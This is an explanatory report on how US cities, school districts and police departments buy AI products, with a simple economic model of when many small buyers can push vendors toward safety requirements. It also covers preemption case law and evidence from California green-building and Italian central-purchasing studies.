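# Local public agencies as buyers of AI and their influence on vendor safety practices

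## How local agencies buy AI and how a purchase can set a requirement

Local agencies are public bodies below state level that buy for themselves, such as cities, police departments, school districts and public hospitals. In the United States, they mostly get their AI from vendors, which are companies that sell AI products, whether or not they built the underlying model. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, and found that five of the seven had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Procurement is the formal process by which a public body acquires goods or services from outside. Its rules are mostly old and general, so a city buys a chatbot under the same rules as a school bus.

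An agency can attach conditions to a purchase, such as asking for bias test results, forbidding the vendor to train models on residents' data, or requiring a log of what the system did. "Safety" here covers accuracy and bias testing, data protection, logging, human review, incident response and limits on use. Some advocates of procurement reform hope these conditions will change how vendors treat all their customers. Johnson and colleagues doubt that purchasing power can do this without other rules to support it.

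### From need to renewal: a chatbot for San José

In October 2025 San José, a Californian city of almost one million people, announced that it wanted a generative AI platform for its 7,000 employees. Departments had reported a growing need for tools that cut repetitive work. The city's news release, *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025), lists the intended uses as summarizing policies and contracts, drafting reports, reviewing code and analyzing data. The city already had some AI tools, but they were fragmented and did not offer secure use at scale, according to *Enterprise Generative AI Chatbot Solution*, a listing on the tender-tracking site HigherGov.

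The city then issued a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which an agency states its needs and vendors compete by submitting written offers to be scored. San José wanted a platform that complied with its digital privacy and AI policies, connected securely to internal data, and let administrators control which data the tool could reach. Vendors could respond from October 20 to December 15, 2025. They also had to meet two requirements unrelated to AI: a San José business tax certificate and a business presence in Santa Clara County. Cities have long used RFPs to pursue general policies alongside technical needs, and AI safety requirements continue that practice.

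Most vendors that hear of an RFP never answer it. When the City of Santa Ana sought a new mobile app for residents in 2024 (not an AI purchase), it notified 978 vendors. Of these, 57 downloaded the documents and 15 sent proposals. Staff judged 14 responsive and recommended one. If those numbers are typical, about a dozen companies would give a written answer to a safety question in an RFP, and only one of them would sign a contract.

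The agency then scores the proposals. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees each scored every proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Safety counts at this stage only if it is one of the criteria. IT reviewers usually check security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems. They do not usually check whether the product works for its stated purpose or how it performs on data unlike its training data, because with ordinary software they assume that the program does what its developers specified.

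The city and the winning vendor negotiate a contract, which the council must approve in some cities. Lawyers on both sides tend to start from their own templates. The contract settles the price, the term, who pays if someone sues over bias, and how much help the vendor owes. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract covered no more than five support calls. A city usually has to sign before it can use a paywalled system, and employees in several cities told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted a contract only after the system had caused harm. Cupertino, a smaller neighbor of San José, addresses some of these problems in *Cupertino Citywide AI Chatbot Solutions and Services* (2025), an RFP for a chatbot that will answer residents. The RFP requires staff to first test the product in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and includes evaluating and monitoring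 the model in the vendor's work.

The agency then uses the system for years. San José planned an initial term of two years with five one-year options to extend, for a total of seven years. At each option date, the city can ask for something new or leave. The switching cost is the money, time and data an agency would give up, and the disruption it would face, to change vendors. When this cost is high enough, the agency stays with a vendor it would otherwise drop, which is called vendor lock-in.

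### Routes that skip steps

Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities by routes other than San José's, although most guidance on buying AI is written for that route.

The most common legal basis for a shortcut is the cost threshold, a dollar amount below which staff may buy without a competition or a negotiated contract. An employee pays with a government purchasing card and accepts the vendor's standard terms. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the threshold sorts purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a reasonable measure for buses or road repairs but a poor one for AI, since a subscription that costs a few dollars a month can take in confidential records. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Public-facing chatbots can also be cheap. CityGrows' *Contract Review Process* (2021), an online contract record, documents a $7,000 website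 chatbot pilot with the vendor Citibot.

Small contracts can also grow. *City Contracts* (Wong, Palmer and Wysong, 2026), an audit of purchasing of all kinds in Berkeley, California, examined service contracts that began below the threshold for council approval and that staff later amended. These contracts grew by an average of $218,026 each without competition. In fiscal year 2024, the city signed 94 contracts, worth $43 million in total, with no documented competition. Little of that money may have gone to AI, but a city that buys road and recycling services this way has the same loose rules when it buys software.

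Employees can adopt free tools without even using a purchasing card. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service that had no proper consent process for collecting data, and an IT leader worried that it could expose residents' information to the vendor. Donations raise a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2018 the public learned that the New Orleans Police Department had been using software from the company Palantir to decide where to send officers. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) recounts that Palantir had donated the software, so the usual requirement of council debate and approval did not apply, and council members did not know about the arrangement. At least one of the seven cities in the interview study requires a contract and a defined scope of work even for gifts.

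In cooperative purchasing, also called piggybacking, one public body runs a competition and negotiates a contract, and others adopt it without running their own competition. In June 2026 staff in Sacramento asked the council to authorize a year of IT buying through such agreements. The City of Sacramento's *Cooperative Purchase Agreements Fiscal Year (FY) 2026/27* (2026) names the national cooperatives OMNIA Partners, Sourcewell and NASPO ValuePoint, along with contracts negotiated by the state of California. The City of Fresno used an OMNIA agreement to buy licenses from Granicus, a government software supplier it had worked with since 2013. Agencies that piggyback often do not renegotiate, so they inherit whatever terms the first buyer accepted. Weak terms spread this way and strong ones would too, so a shared contract is a more promising place for a safety clause than its reputation as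 a shortcut suggests.

AI can also arrive without a purchase, when a vendor adds it to software already under contract. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Employees found it harder to deal with AI features in office software that the city could not do without. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments, advises cities to write contracts that require vendors to disclose AI components, announce new AI features and let the city opt out. It also recommends reviewing every AI tool, regardless of cost. Three of the seven interviewed cities had set up their own AI review, separate from formal procurement. Such a review can catch free and cheap tools if staff submit them.

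### The forms a requirement takes

The mildest form of requirement is a question to the vendor. Many US agencies take their questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local agencies that San José started in 2023 to share AI policies and purchasing templates. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open questions for vendors on topics such as training data, test conditions and measured performance. The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* places an AI factsheet in the solicitation phase, when vendors are still competing and have most reason to answer. But the agency may find it hard to hold the vendor to its answers unless the contract incorporates them. Staff may also struggle to tell whether an answer is good. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures and then had no way to judge whether they were acceptable.

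When an agency scores vendors' answers about safety, those answers count toward who wins the contract. In the RFP templates of the City and County of San Francisco, departments write their own questions and score the responses. A vendor with poor safety answers loses points but can make them up elsewhere, for example on price. If safety is an entry condition instead, a vendor must meet it to be considered at all. Denver set out to create a pool of pre-qualified AI vendors, and Cities Today's *Denver issues RFP for AI city solutions* reports that applicants had to successfully complete a third-party bias assessment. An agency can enforce a scored criterion or an entry condition by choosing another vendor, but it loses that power once it has chosen, unless the contract repeats the requirement.

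A court can enforce a requirement if it is written into the contract as a duty. The City of Everett, Washington, has terms that require the vendor Govstream to give the city the means to monitor its AI features, including measures such as false positive and false negative rates, and to supply evidence on algorithmic bias. If a vendor breaks such a duty, the city can withhold payment, terminate or sue, depending on the contract. How much the duty protects the city depends on its wording. A duty to provide the means of measuring errors is fairly easy to check, but it does not by itself limit how many errors the system may make, and someone at the city has to review the measurements.

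When a requirement is a condition of renewal, the agency does not need to prove a breach. It can tell the vendor what it expects and let the renewal option lapse if the vendor does not deliver. This is simple in principle, and San José could do it five times. In practice, the agency's influence depends on how hard it is to switch products, and switching tends to get harder as staff build the product into their work.

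Reviewers' authority inside the agency matters as much as the legal form. One IT director in the interview study worked in a city that required a review before any AI purchase. She turned down a product when the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. Elsewhere, reviewers could object to a purchase but not block it, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

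### How a vendor can respond

Suppose a city demands that a chatbot vendor stop training its models on what city employees type. The vendor can stop training on any customer's input, or add a setting that turns training off for this one city. It can sign the clause or fill in the form without changing its practice. It can refuse, perhaps on grounds of intellectual property, and leave the city to decide whether to buy anyway. Or it can withdraw from the sale.

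The city gets what it asked for under either of the first two responses, and its staff might not notice which one the vendor chose, but the difference is large for other customers. If the vendor changes the product for everyone, a school district that never asked for the protection gets it too, an effect called spillover. If the vendor adds a setting for one buyer, the district gets no protection unless it learns that the setting exists and has the standing to request it. If the vendor complies only on paper, the city believes it has protection that it lacks, and the problem is hard to detect because vendors often deny cities access to models and training data. If the vendor refuses or withdraws, the city at least knows where it stands, but the product doesn't change.

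So a buyer sets a requirement for the whole market only if the vendor makes the change for every customer, and even then the change covers only that vendor's customers until competitors follow. A purchase can still do some good without such a change. Johnson and colleagues describe a vendor of autonomous drones that was open about the system's limitations. The city used this information to rewrite its own policy and keep the drones out of places where their accuracy was low, which made residents safer without any change to the drone itself.

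### Many buyers, central buyers and central standards

The number of possible buyers is very large. Silva and Wintemute (2026), in *Government Organization Summary Report*, a publication of the US Census Bureau, count 91,438 local governments in 2025:

| Type of local government | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Counties | 3,031 |
| Municipalities | 19,489 |
| Townships | 16,184 |
| Independent school districts | 12,535 |
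| Other special districts (utilities, libraries, fire protection and so on) | 40,199 |

Another 1,318 school systems belong to another government, such as a city or county, for a total of 13,853. *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies, including 11,824 local police departments. Most of these departments are part of a city or town government, so the police figures should not be added to the census total of governments. None of these figures measures how many agencies buy AI.

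In 2018, 7,055 police agencies, or 40%, had fewer than ten full-time equivalent officers. A department that small seems unlikely to negotiate over error rates. The 80 agencies with 1,000 or more officers employed 29% of all full-time sworn personnel. If sales roughly follow the number of officers, a vendor has much more reason to listen to these large agencies than to the rest.

Small agencies can overcome their size through a central buyer, which sets purchase terms for many agencies at once. The General Services Administration (GSA) does this for the US federal government, and in June 2026 California took on the role for one AI product. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that state and local agencies can get Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, at a discount through a state technology portal. The discount is 50% for state agencies, and the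 deal includes training and technical support. A central buyer has more bargaining power than a single town, but it may use that power to get a lower price rather than safety terms. Any safety terms it does obtain apply only to purchases under its agreement.

A central standard is a rule or technical requirement that applies to vendors whoever the buyer is. Several of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted one. They were tired of arguing, contract by contract, for things like a plain account of how a vendor would use residents' data, which they thought every company should have to provide before it could sell at all. A city can also use its own contracts to apply a standard that someone else wrote. San Francisco, for example, asks vendors of public-facing technology to attest that they comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of technical rules from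 an outside body. Where a central standard has the force of law, a vendor can still comply only on paper, but it can no longer avoid the requirement by turning down one city and selling the same product to another.

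## Theory: when many small buyers can move a vendor

A vendor can usually afford to lose one city. Whether it can afford to lose many depends on how much profit they bring in, how likely they are to leave, and what it would cost to give them what they want. A simple model combines these quantities, using fictional numbers for illustration.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that some agencies ask a vendor to run a yearly bias test on its product. Call the yearly cost of the test F, the yearly profit from one agency m, and the chance that an agency leaves if the vendor refuses p. Refusing then costs the vendor p × m a year, on average, for each agency that insists. The vendor agrees to the test if these expected losses add up to more than its cost:

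sum of (p × m) over all insisting agencies > F

An agency that wants the test but would never leave has a p of zero and adds nothing to the sum.

Let m be $40,000 and F be $2 million. If every insisting agency is certain to leave, the vendor breaks even when 50 of them put $2 million at risk, and one more agency would tip the decision. But most agencies are not certain to leave over a bias test. If p is 0.2, each agency puts $8,000 at risk, and the break-even number rises to 250.

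Both figures assume that the agencies all ask for the same test. Suppose instead that they ask for five versions of the test, each costing $2 million, and that no agency accepts another version's results. Each version now needs 250 agencies behind it, or 1,250 in total. If a market of 1,000 agencies splits evenly, each version has 200 supporters, who put $1.6 million at risk for the vendor. The vendor does best to reject all five, even though every agency insisted on a bias test. The buyers do better with an uneven split. If 300 agencies support one version, they put $2.4 million at risk and get their test, whatever the other 700 do.

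The $40,000 figure is plausible for a state contract but much too high for many local purchases. The Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy organization, analyzed more than 600 state contracts and found a median value of about $1 million. At a 20% profit margin, a five-year contract of that size would earn the vendor $40,000 a year. A $7,000 chatbot pilot would earn $1,400 at the same margin, so a $2 million test would be justified only if more than 1,400 such customers were certain to leave without it.

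Large buyers have more influence on a vendor. A big city that pays a vendor $800,000 a year and has a 50% chance of leaving creates an expected loss of $400,000 a year, as much as 50 of the small agencies in the example. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes the US Department of Defense, at the far end of the scale, as the federal government's biggest technology buyer, whose contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond the military.

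Even a buyer of that size does not always get its way, and it may not want more safety. Tillipman (2026) recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although it had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon and amended it within days, after employees protested and users began a boycott. The simple model leaves out a vendor's own convictions and the customers and staff it might lose by agreeing.

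### Pooling, common wording and easier switching

Agencies gain little from pooling if they merely submit their demands together. Fifty agencies that each have a 20% chance of leaving put $400,000 at risk, whether they negotiate separately or together. Pooling helps when it changes what the members do. If they commit to leaving together, the probability that each one leaves, p, rises to 1, and 51 agencies are enough to move the vendor. Pooling can also bring in agencies that would never have insisted alone. Suppose 60 agencies care about the test, which puts $480,000 at risk. They persuade a purchasing cooperative with 300 members to make the test a condition of its shared contract. If the other members are just as likely to leave, the cooperative puts $2.4 million at risk.

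Common wording cuts the number of agencies needed in the example from 1,250 to 250, without any agency becoming more willing to leave. It is probably the easiest of the three changes to make, but it is hard to sustain. Johnson and colleagues found that most of the cities they interviewed did not plan to use the GovAI Coalition's templates as written, and instead picked the items that mattered most to them. A popular clause can still gather enough support if cities choose different clauses and leave the text unchanged, but its support splits if each city's lawyers rewrite it.

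The same problem can arise among states. In March 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to develop certification requirements for AI vendors. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), an opinion piece that welcomes the order, warns that 50 states may soon have 50 procurement standards. That would be costly for vendors if the standards conflict, but if they differ only in strictness, a vendor can satisfy every state by meeting the strictest one.

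Lower switching costs raise p, the chance that an agency will leave. If easier data transfer raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, the number of agencies needed falls from 250 to 100. With five competing versions, the number needed is 500, which is still within a market of 1,000 agencies. An agency's p is highest before it signs, so a demand in an RFP has more influence than the same demand three years later.

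| Situation | Chance of leaving (p) | Versions of the demand | Agencies needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agency is certain to leave | 1.0 | 1 | 50 |
| Most agencies would stay | 0.2 | 1 | 250 |
| Most would stay, and demands split | 0.2 | 5 | 1,250 |
| Switching is easier, but demands split | 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
| Switching is easier, and wording is common | 0.5 | 1 | 100 |

To influence a vendor, an agency also needs other suppliers it can switch to. In a post on police surveillance technology, the law blog Balkinization (2018) described police agencies as customers in highly concentrated markets. If only two or three suppliers exist and all refuse the same clause, an agency gains nothing by leaving, and the vendors know it. The public sector may also be a small part of a vendor's business. Joh (2017), who studies surveillance vendors' influence on policing, notes that for sellers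 of big data tools, police departments are "just another group of customers."

### Free-riding and spillover

So far the agencies in the example have been willing to insist, but each has a reason to free-ride, or leave the insisting to others. Insisting takes staff time, delays the purchase and may raise the price, while a better-tested product benefits every customer, including those that kept quiet. Suppose that insisting costs an agency $5,000 and that the test is worth $20,000 to it. The test is then worth $20 million to 1,000 agencies together, far more than the $2 million it costs to run plus the $1.25 million it costs 250 agencies to insist. But an agency that considers only its own budget will insist only if it sees more than a 25% chance that its demand will tip the vendor's decision, and few small agencies could believe their chance is that high.

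Free-riding is less of a problem if part of the benefit goes only to the buyers who insist on it. *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (Coglianese and Lampmann, 2021) describes a Houston school district that used a private firm's algorithm to evaluate teachers and relied on the scores when deciding whom to fire. The teachers' union sued. The firm claimed trade secret protection, so the district could not supply the information it needed to defend itself, and the court allowed the case to go to a jury. A district with a disclosure clause is better protected in court whether or not any other district has one. Agencies should therefore be more willing to fight for access to information than for a general improvement in the product.

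Spillover makes free-riding possible. Suppose 250 agencies have obtained the bias test they wanted, and the vendor has 750 other customers. The vendor will extend a safety measure to the others if that costs less than treating them differently. Sending them the test report might cost $10 each, or $7,500 in total, while keeping two versions of the product might cost $100,000 a year. In that case everyone gets the report. If the agencies had instead required human review of flagged outputs, at $1,000 per customer, extending it would cost $750,000, so the vendor would provide it only to the agencies that asked.

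A vendor may have commercial reasons not to offer every customer a feature that is technically easy to provide. It can turn off training on customer data with a single setting, but it loses useful data each time it does this for another customer. It may also reserve a feature for a premium plan, even if copying that feature to other customers costs nothing.

Coglianese and Lampmann expect considerable spillover because a vendor that has to meet public accountability terms may find it easier to adopt the same practices for all its clients. They cite California cities whose green building rules seem to have influenced private builders. The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022) predicts that the effect will begin with large contractors that serve both public and private clients, and gives data encryption as an example of government contracts nudging companies toward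 a standard.

This is difficult to apply to local agencies because Coglianese and Lampmann write mainly about custom systems and services, not mass-market products. An agency that orders a custom system can negotiate in detail, but a safeguard built for its own data may be of little use to anyone else. Safeguards spread most easily in standard products, which cities often buy under a cost threshold, on the vendor's terms. Agencies therefore often have the most room to negotiate on purchases that do less for other buyers. A shared contract for a standard product is one of the few arrangements that could let agencies negotiate safeguards that also reach other buyers.

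### The case for letting buyers differ

Differences among buyers are pure waste, as in the example, only if somebody already knows which requirement is best. For AI products, the best requirement is often unclear, and a single central rule could impose a useless test on everyone. Coglianese and Lampmann count the freedom to experiment as an advantage of contracts, because agencies can try new terms and gradually adapt them as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature.

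Using several independently designed bias tests reduces the risk that every agency relies on a bad one. Suppose that anyone who designs a test has a 40% chance of choosing one that misses the important failures. If a central body designs the only test, there is a 40% chance that the whole market relies on a bad one. If five groups of agencies design tests independently, the chance that all five are bad is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. Spreading decisions across agencies also makes lobbying harder, because a vendor that wants weaker rules has to persuade hundreds of city councils separately instead of one central body.

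Both arguments depend on the buyers being independent, and often they are not. Agencies copy one another's templates, listen to the same consultants and accept the same vendor contracts, so one flawed template can spread the same mistake to hundreds of them. Vendors also have to agree to the experiments. At $2 million per version, as the example showed, they may agree to none. At $100,000 per version, a more likely figure for a set of written disclosures, 13 agencies with a p of 0.2 would be enough to get one version, and 65 split evenly among the five versions could get them all.

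This suggests that agencies can each use their own wording for requirements that are cheap to meet, as questions and disclosures usually are, but should agree on common wording before they ask for something expensive. They also need to compare results so that cities can learn from each other's better clauses.

Some differences should be permanent. Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, points out that communities vary in their crime rates, politics and how trustworthy their police are, and argues that local governments are well placed to fit surveillance policy to these conditions. Her argument is strongest for rules about use, such as when an officer may run a face through a database. It is much weaker for error testing, because a city gains little from having its own way of counting false matches.

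### What legal scholars expect from procurement

Crump is mainly concerned that local purchases often reflect policy set elsewhere. The federal government gives police departments grants to buy surveillance equipment, which spreads its priorities to agencies it does not control. Between fiscal years 2003 and 2014, two Homeland Security programs alone awarded $9.9 billion and $8.4 billion for equipment, training and planning. Few programs record how much of their money goes to surveillance.

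Her three case studies show how little elected officials knew. Seattle's council approved a police drone without realizing it. "We didn't even know we owned drones," one member said later. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a center that would connect the city's surveillance systems. In San Diego, a regional agency introduced facial recognition while the elected officials who supervised the agency were only dimly aware of the project. A council that knows so little about a purchase cannot insist on terms, and a police department spending a federal grant has less reason to walk away over them.

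San Diego's regional agency adopted a policy after the controversy. Officers could use the tool only to identify certain people they had detained, or people who could not identify themselves, and had to delete the photos within 24 hours. These were real safeguards, but they applied to the police and did not require the vendor to change its product for other customers.

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) criticize what they call a procurement mindset, in which agencies buy machine learning systems as if they were ordinary machinery, even though the design settles policy questions such as whether false positives are worse than false negatives. Wisconsin courts, for example, used a commercial tool, COMPAS, to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. When a defendant challenged it, the courts could not determine how the software took gender into account,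 and Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that the state had left that choice to the vendor.

They propose treating such purchases as policymaking, with reasoned explanations, expert advice and public participation. They also want centers of expertise that serve many agencies. In the example, more agencies would then know enough to insist, and each would find it easier to do so.

Coglianese and Lampmann are more optimistic about ordinary contracts. They propose that vendors disclose a system's goal, the results of its validation tests and each affected person's own data. They argue that these disclosures should not normally expose trade secrets, and that a judge could examine truly secret material in private. These requirements are fairly easy for vendors to meet, so a modest number of buyers might secure them. They also argue that this would not ask too much of procurement officers, because officers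 already negotiate over transparency and many other terms.

The two articles draw different lessons from the same research. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Mulligan and Bamberger stress that only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and details of its development. Coglianese and Lampmann stress that many of the contracts did not simply give vendors the secrecy they wanted, and that vendors often claimed less when they had to mark the passages they considered secret. Both readings can be right, because agencies have some bargaining power but cannot use it to obtain records they did not ask for when they signed the contract.

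In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells (2024) sharply criticizes this approach. The United Kingdom has relied on contracts and thin guidance to govern public sector AI, which he calls a "regulatory hallucination," a plausible but wrong answer given with confidence. His first objection is that a procurement office is supposed to discipline both the vendor and the department that wants the product, but it normally works for that department. The US cities whose reviewers could object to a purchase but not stop it had the same problem.

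Sanchez-Graells also argues that vendors end up writing the rules. A contract may require a "fair" system, but the buyer has no detailed definition of fairness and falls back on industry standards. The vendor then sets the benchmark and assesses itself against it. Orla Lynskey, reviewing the article for the law site Jotwell, finds the argument persuasive and thinks it also applies outside the UK.

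This objection is a problem for the simple model, which assumes that a vendor either complies or refuses. Suppose the vendor can also produce a $100,000 report that looks like a bias test, and that each agency has a one in four chance of noticing. An agency that notices leaves with the usual probability of 0.2. By faking compliance, the vendor saves $1.9 million and faces an expected loss of only $2,000 for each agency that insists on the test. The real test would therefore become worthwhile only if 950 agencies, almost the entire market, insisted on it. If every agency could detect the fake, the number would fall to 238. An agency's ability to check the report thus matters as much as its willingness to leave, and small agencies can rarely check alone.

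Sanchez-Graells would give the task to an independent authority that certifies systems and authorizes their use. Drawing on US military contracts, Tillipman argues that contracts bind only those who sign them and lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. Her examples involve national security, where the stakes and secrecy are unusual, but a city's chatbot contract also binds only its signatories. If the same product harms a resident of the next town, she has no claim under that contract.

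### When buying counts as regulating

In the United States, federal law displaces state and local rules that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. A city that fears preemption might put its rule into purchase contracts instead of an ordinance. Whether this works depends on the market participant doctrine, which frees a state or local government from some of the limits on it as a regulator when it acts like an ordinary buyer or owner. The leading cases do not involve AI, so applying them to AI contracts is partly guesswork.

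*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) shows the limits of the doctrine. Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had violated federal labor law three times within five years, and each ban lasted three years. It blacklisted Gould Inc. over violations by divisions outside Wisconsin that Gould no longer owned. Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as "a distinction without a difference." Wisconsin had admitted that its purpose was to deter violations, and the ban had no connection to the quality of anything the state bought.

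The Court noted that at least four other states had similar laws, and that each additional law weakened the federal labor board's control over enforcement. The combined pressure that makes small buyers effective can therefore count against them in court, at least where Congress has set up a comprehensive federal scheme.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a public buyer in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts water authority was under a court order to clean up the harbor, a project expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years, and it needed to avoid strikes. It required every successful bidder to accept a labor agreement covering the project. The Court allowed this because the authority was managing its own property and wanted the work done efficiently, as a private owner might.

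The Court used taxis to explain the difference. Los Angeles could not make a taxi company settle a strike as a condition of renewing its operating license. If the city had been buying taxi rides for its employees and the strike had interrupted the service, the city might have been free to threaten to hire another company. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, later applied *Boston Harbor* to New York City and upheld its labor agreements for certain construction projects.

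*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) extended limits on state purchasing beyond labor law. Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, now Myanmar. Congress then passed its own sanctions and gave the president discretion to adjust them. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law because it interfered with that discretion, even though the state was acting as a buyer and had much the same goal as Congress.

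These cases suggest that a city is safest when a condition concerns the product it is buying. A demand for error rates on its own chatbot, or for a log of what the chatbot told residents, resembles the condition in *Boston Harbor*. A refusal to deal with any company that trains models on personal data anywhere looks more like the one in *Gould*, if a federal law governs the same conduct. The stated purpose matters too. According to Bloomberg Government, California's order describes procurement as one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior." This fairly summarizes reformers' hopes, but a vendor's lawyers could cite it in a preemption case as evidence that the state meant to regulate.

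A city can therefore seek spillover to other customers with less legal risk if it asks for safeguards only on its own purchase and lets the vendor decide whether a single version for everyone is cheaper. The protection under *Boston Harbor* depends on there being no sign that Congress wanted to restrict the state as an owner, so a federal AI statute could remove that protection by expressly covering purchase conditions.

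## Measured effects of public purchasing in other markets

In the previous section's model, a requirement can spread beyond the buyers who insist on it if those buyers all ask for the same thing and the vendor can meet it at a fixed cost. Economists have tested parts of this idea in the markets for buildings, office supplies and medicines. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of AI vendors' safety practices, so the measured effects come from products that differ from software in important ways.

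### Green buildings in California

By 2008, 40 California cities had adopted a green building policy. Most required the city's own new buildings to meet LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a rating scheme that awards points for features ranging from bike racks to the cleanup of polluted land. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) asked whether private developers also adopted LEED in cities where the rules applied only to government buildings.

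The cities with a policy were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a plain comparison would have overstated the policy's effect by including buildings that developers would have built anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities into cells by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a stand-in for environmental taste. They kept only the cells that contained cities both with and without a policy, which left 26 cities with a policy and 180 comparison cities. Within each cell, they weighted the cities without a policy to balance those with one. If a cell held two cities with a policy and ten without, for example, each of the ten counted as one fifth of a city. The two groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which the matching had not used.

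Simcoe and Toffel then related total private LEED registrations by 2008 to the number of years since a city had adopted its policy. Developers register a building to declare that they intend to certify it. Simcoe and Toffel did the same analysis for the number of LEED Accredited Professionals (architects, contractors and others who have passed an exam on the standard). They repeated both analyses for 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did.

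| Outcome | Extra per year of policy | Compared with the average total per city |
|---|---|---|
| Private LEED registrations, cities with a policy | 2.1 | 30% |
| Private LEED registrations, neighboring cities | 0.15 | 12% |
| Accredited professionals, cities with a policy | 9.2 | 22% |
| Accredited professionals, neighboring cities | 0.7 | 10% |

The result for accredited professionals in cities with a policy is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The increase in neighboring cities strengthens the case, because favorable treatment by a policy city's own permit office cannot explain that increase.

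A before-and-after comparison gave weaker results. Private registrations grew faster after a city adopted a policy, but the change was statistically significant only in the larger group of neighboring cities, not in the 26 cities with policies. However, professionals in the neighboring cities had begun to seek accreditation at a higher rate before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public discussion of a coming policy may explain this, but something else may have been driving growth in those areas.

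Simcoe and Toffel's preferred explanation is that the policies broke a deadlock by making the city a guaranteed first customer. Developers hesitated to build to LEED while few local professionals knew it, and professionals hesitated to learn it while few developers wanted it. Simcoe and Toffel tested this using policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which could increase the regional supply of professionals but were unlikely to influence local developers directly. More professionals led to more private registrations, and each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals. They found no sign that the policies worked mainly by raising awareness, in which case the effect should have been larger in greener cities.

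Fixed costs play a similar role in AI. In 2004 the LEED exam cost about $350, and a professional who passed could use the knowledge for any client. An auditor who learns to test chatbots for one city could also test them for another, provided both cities accept the same test. The green building policies largely met this condition, since 90% of the policies with a purchasing rule named LEED. Certification also made compliance visible, often with a plaque in the lobby. But an AI certificate could soon be out of date, because a vendor can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a certified building changes slowly.

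The commercial conditions that helped LEED spread may not hold for AI. Certified buildings earned 3 to 5% higher rents, which gave developers their own reason to adopt LEED. Government also accounted for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction, and Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where government buys a small share. They measured how widely certification spread, not its environmental benefits, and some observers doubt that every certified building saves energy. An AI certificate could likewise spread without making products much safer.

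### Central buying in Italy

In 2000, Italy set up Consip, a national purchasing agency that negotiates framework agreements. Under these agreements, a supplier commits to a price and terms, and public bodies can then place orders. In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) used Consip's introduction to study what public bodies paid for standardized goods. According to Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023) in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, the study found that bodies that bought through Consip saved 28% on average.

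Bandiera and colleagues attribute 83% of the waste they estimated to passive waste, from which the official gains nothing, and the rest to active waste, such as bribery. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008) reason that if the bodies with the highest costs are the most likely to switch to the central agency, corruption probably didn't keep their costs high. This suggests that many public bodies get poor terms because they buy badly, a problem that outside help can reduce.

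Consip entered the markets for different goods at different times, which let Lotti and colleagues compare prices before and after each entry. They found that public bodies buying on their own, rather than through Consip, paid 22% less after it entered. Prices stayed low even after Consip's agreements ended, when buyers could no longer bargain by threatening to use them, so the researchers conclude that buyers mainly learned from Consip's published prices. The savings came mostly from complex goods, such as laptops and projectors, and from the least efficient buyers.

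Many local agencies that buy AI have a similar information problem. If a central buyer published the error rates and contract terms it had obtained, a small city could use them as a benchmark without joining the central contract. But error rates are harder to compare than prices because they depend on the test data and the model version.

Italy later made central buying compulsory for some goods. *The impact of centralization on procurement outcomes and market structure* (Clark, Coviello and De Leverano, 2024) studied hospital orders in the Lazio region, where hospitals had to buy devices such as pacemakers and stents centrally from 2016. Prices fell by 14% relative to those of devices that hospitals could still buy themselves, with no significant effect on delivery times. The authorities split contracts into lots to protect competition, and the number of suppliers rose, but all of the increase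 came from large firms, which could eventually drive smaller ones out of the market.

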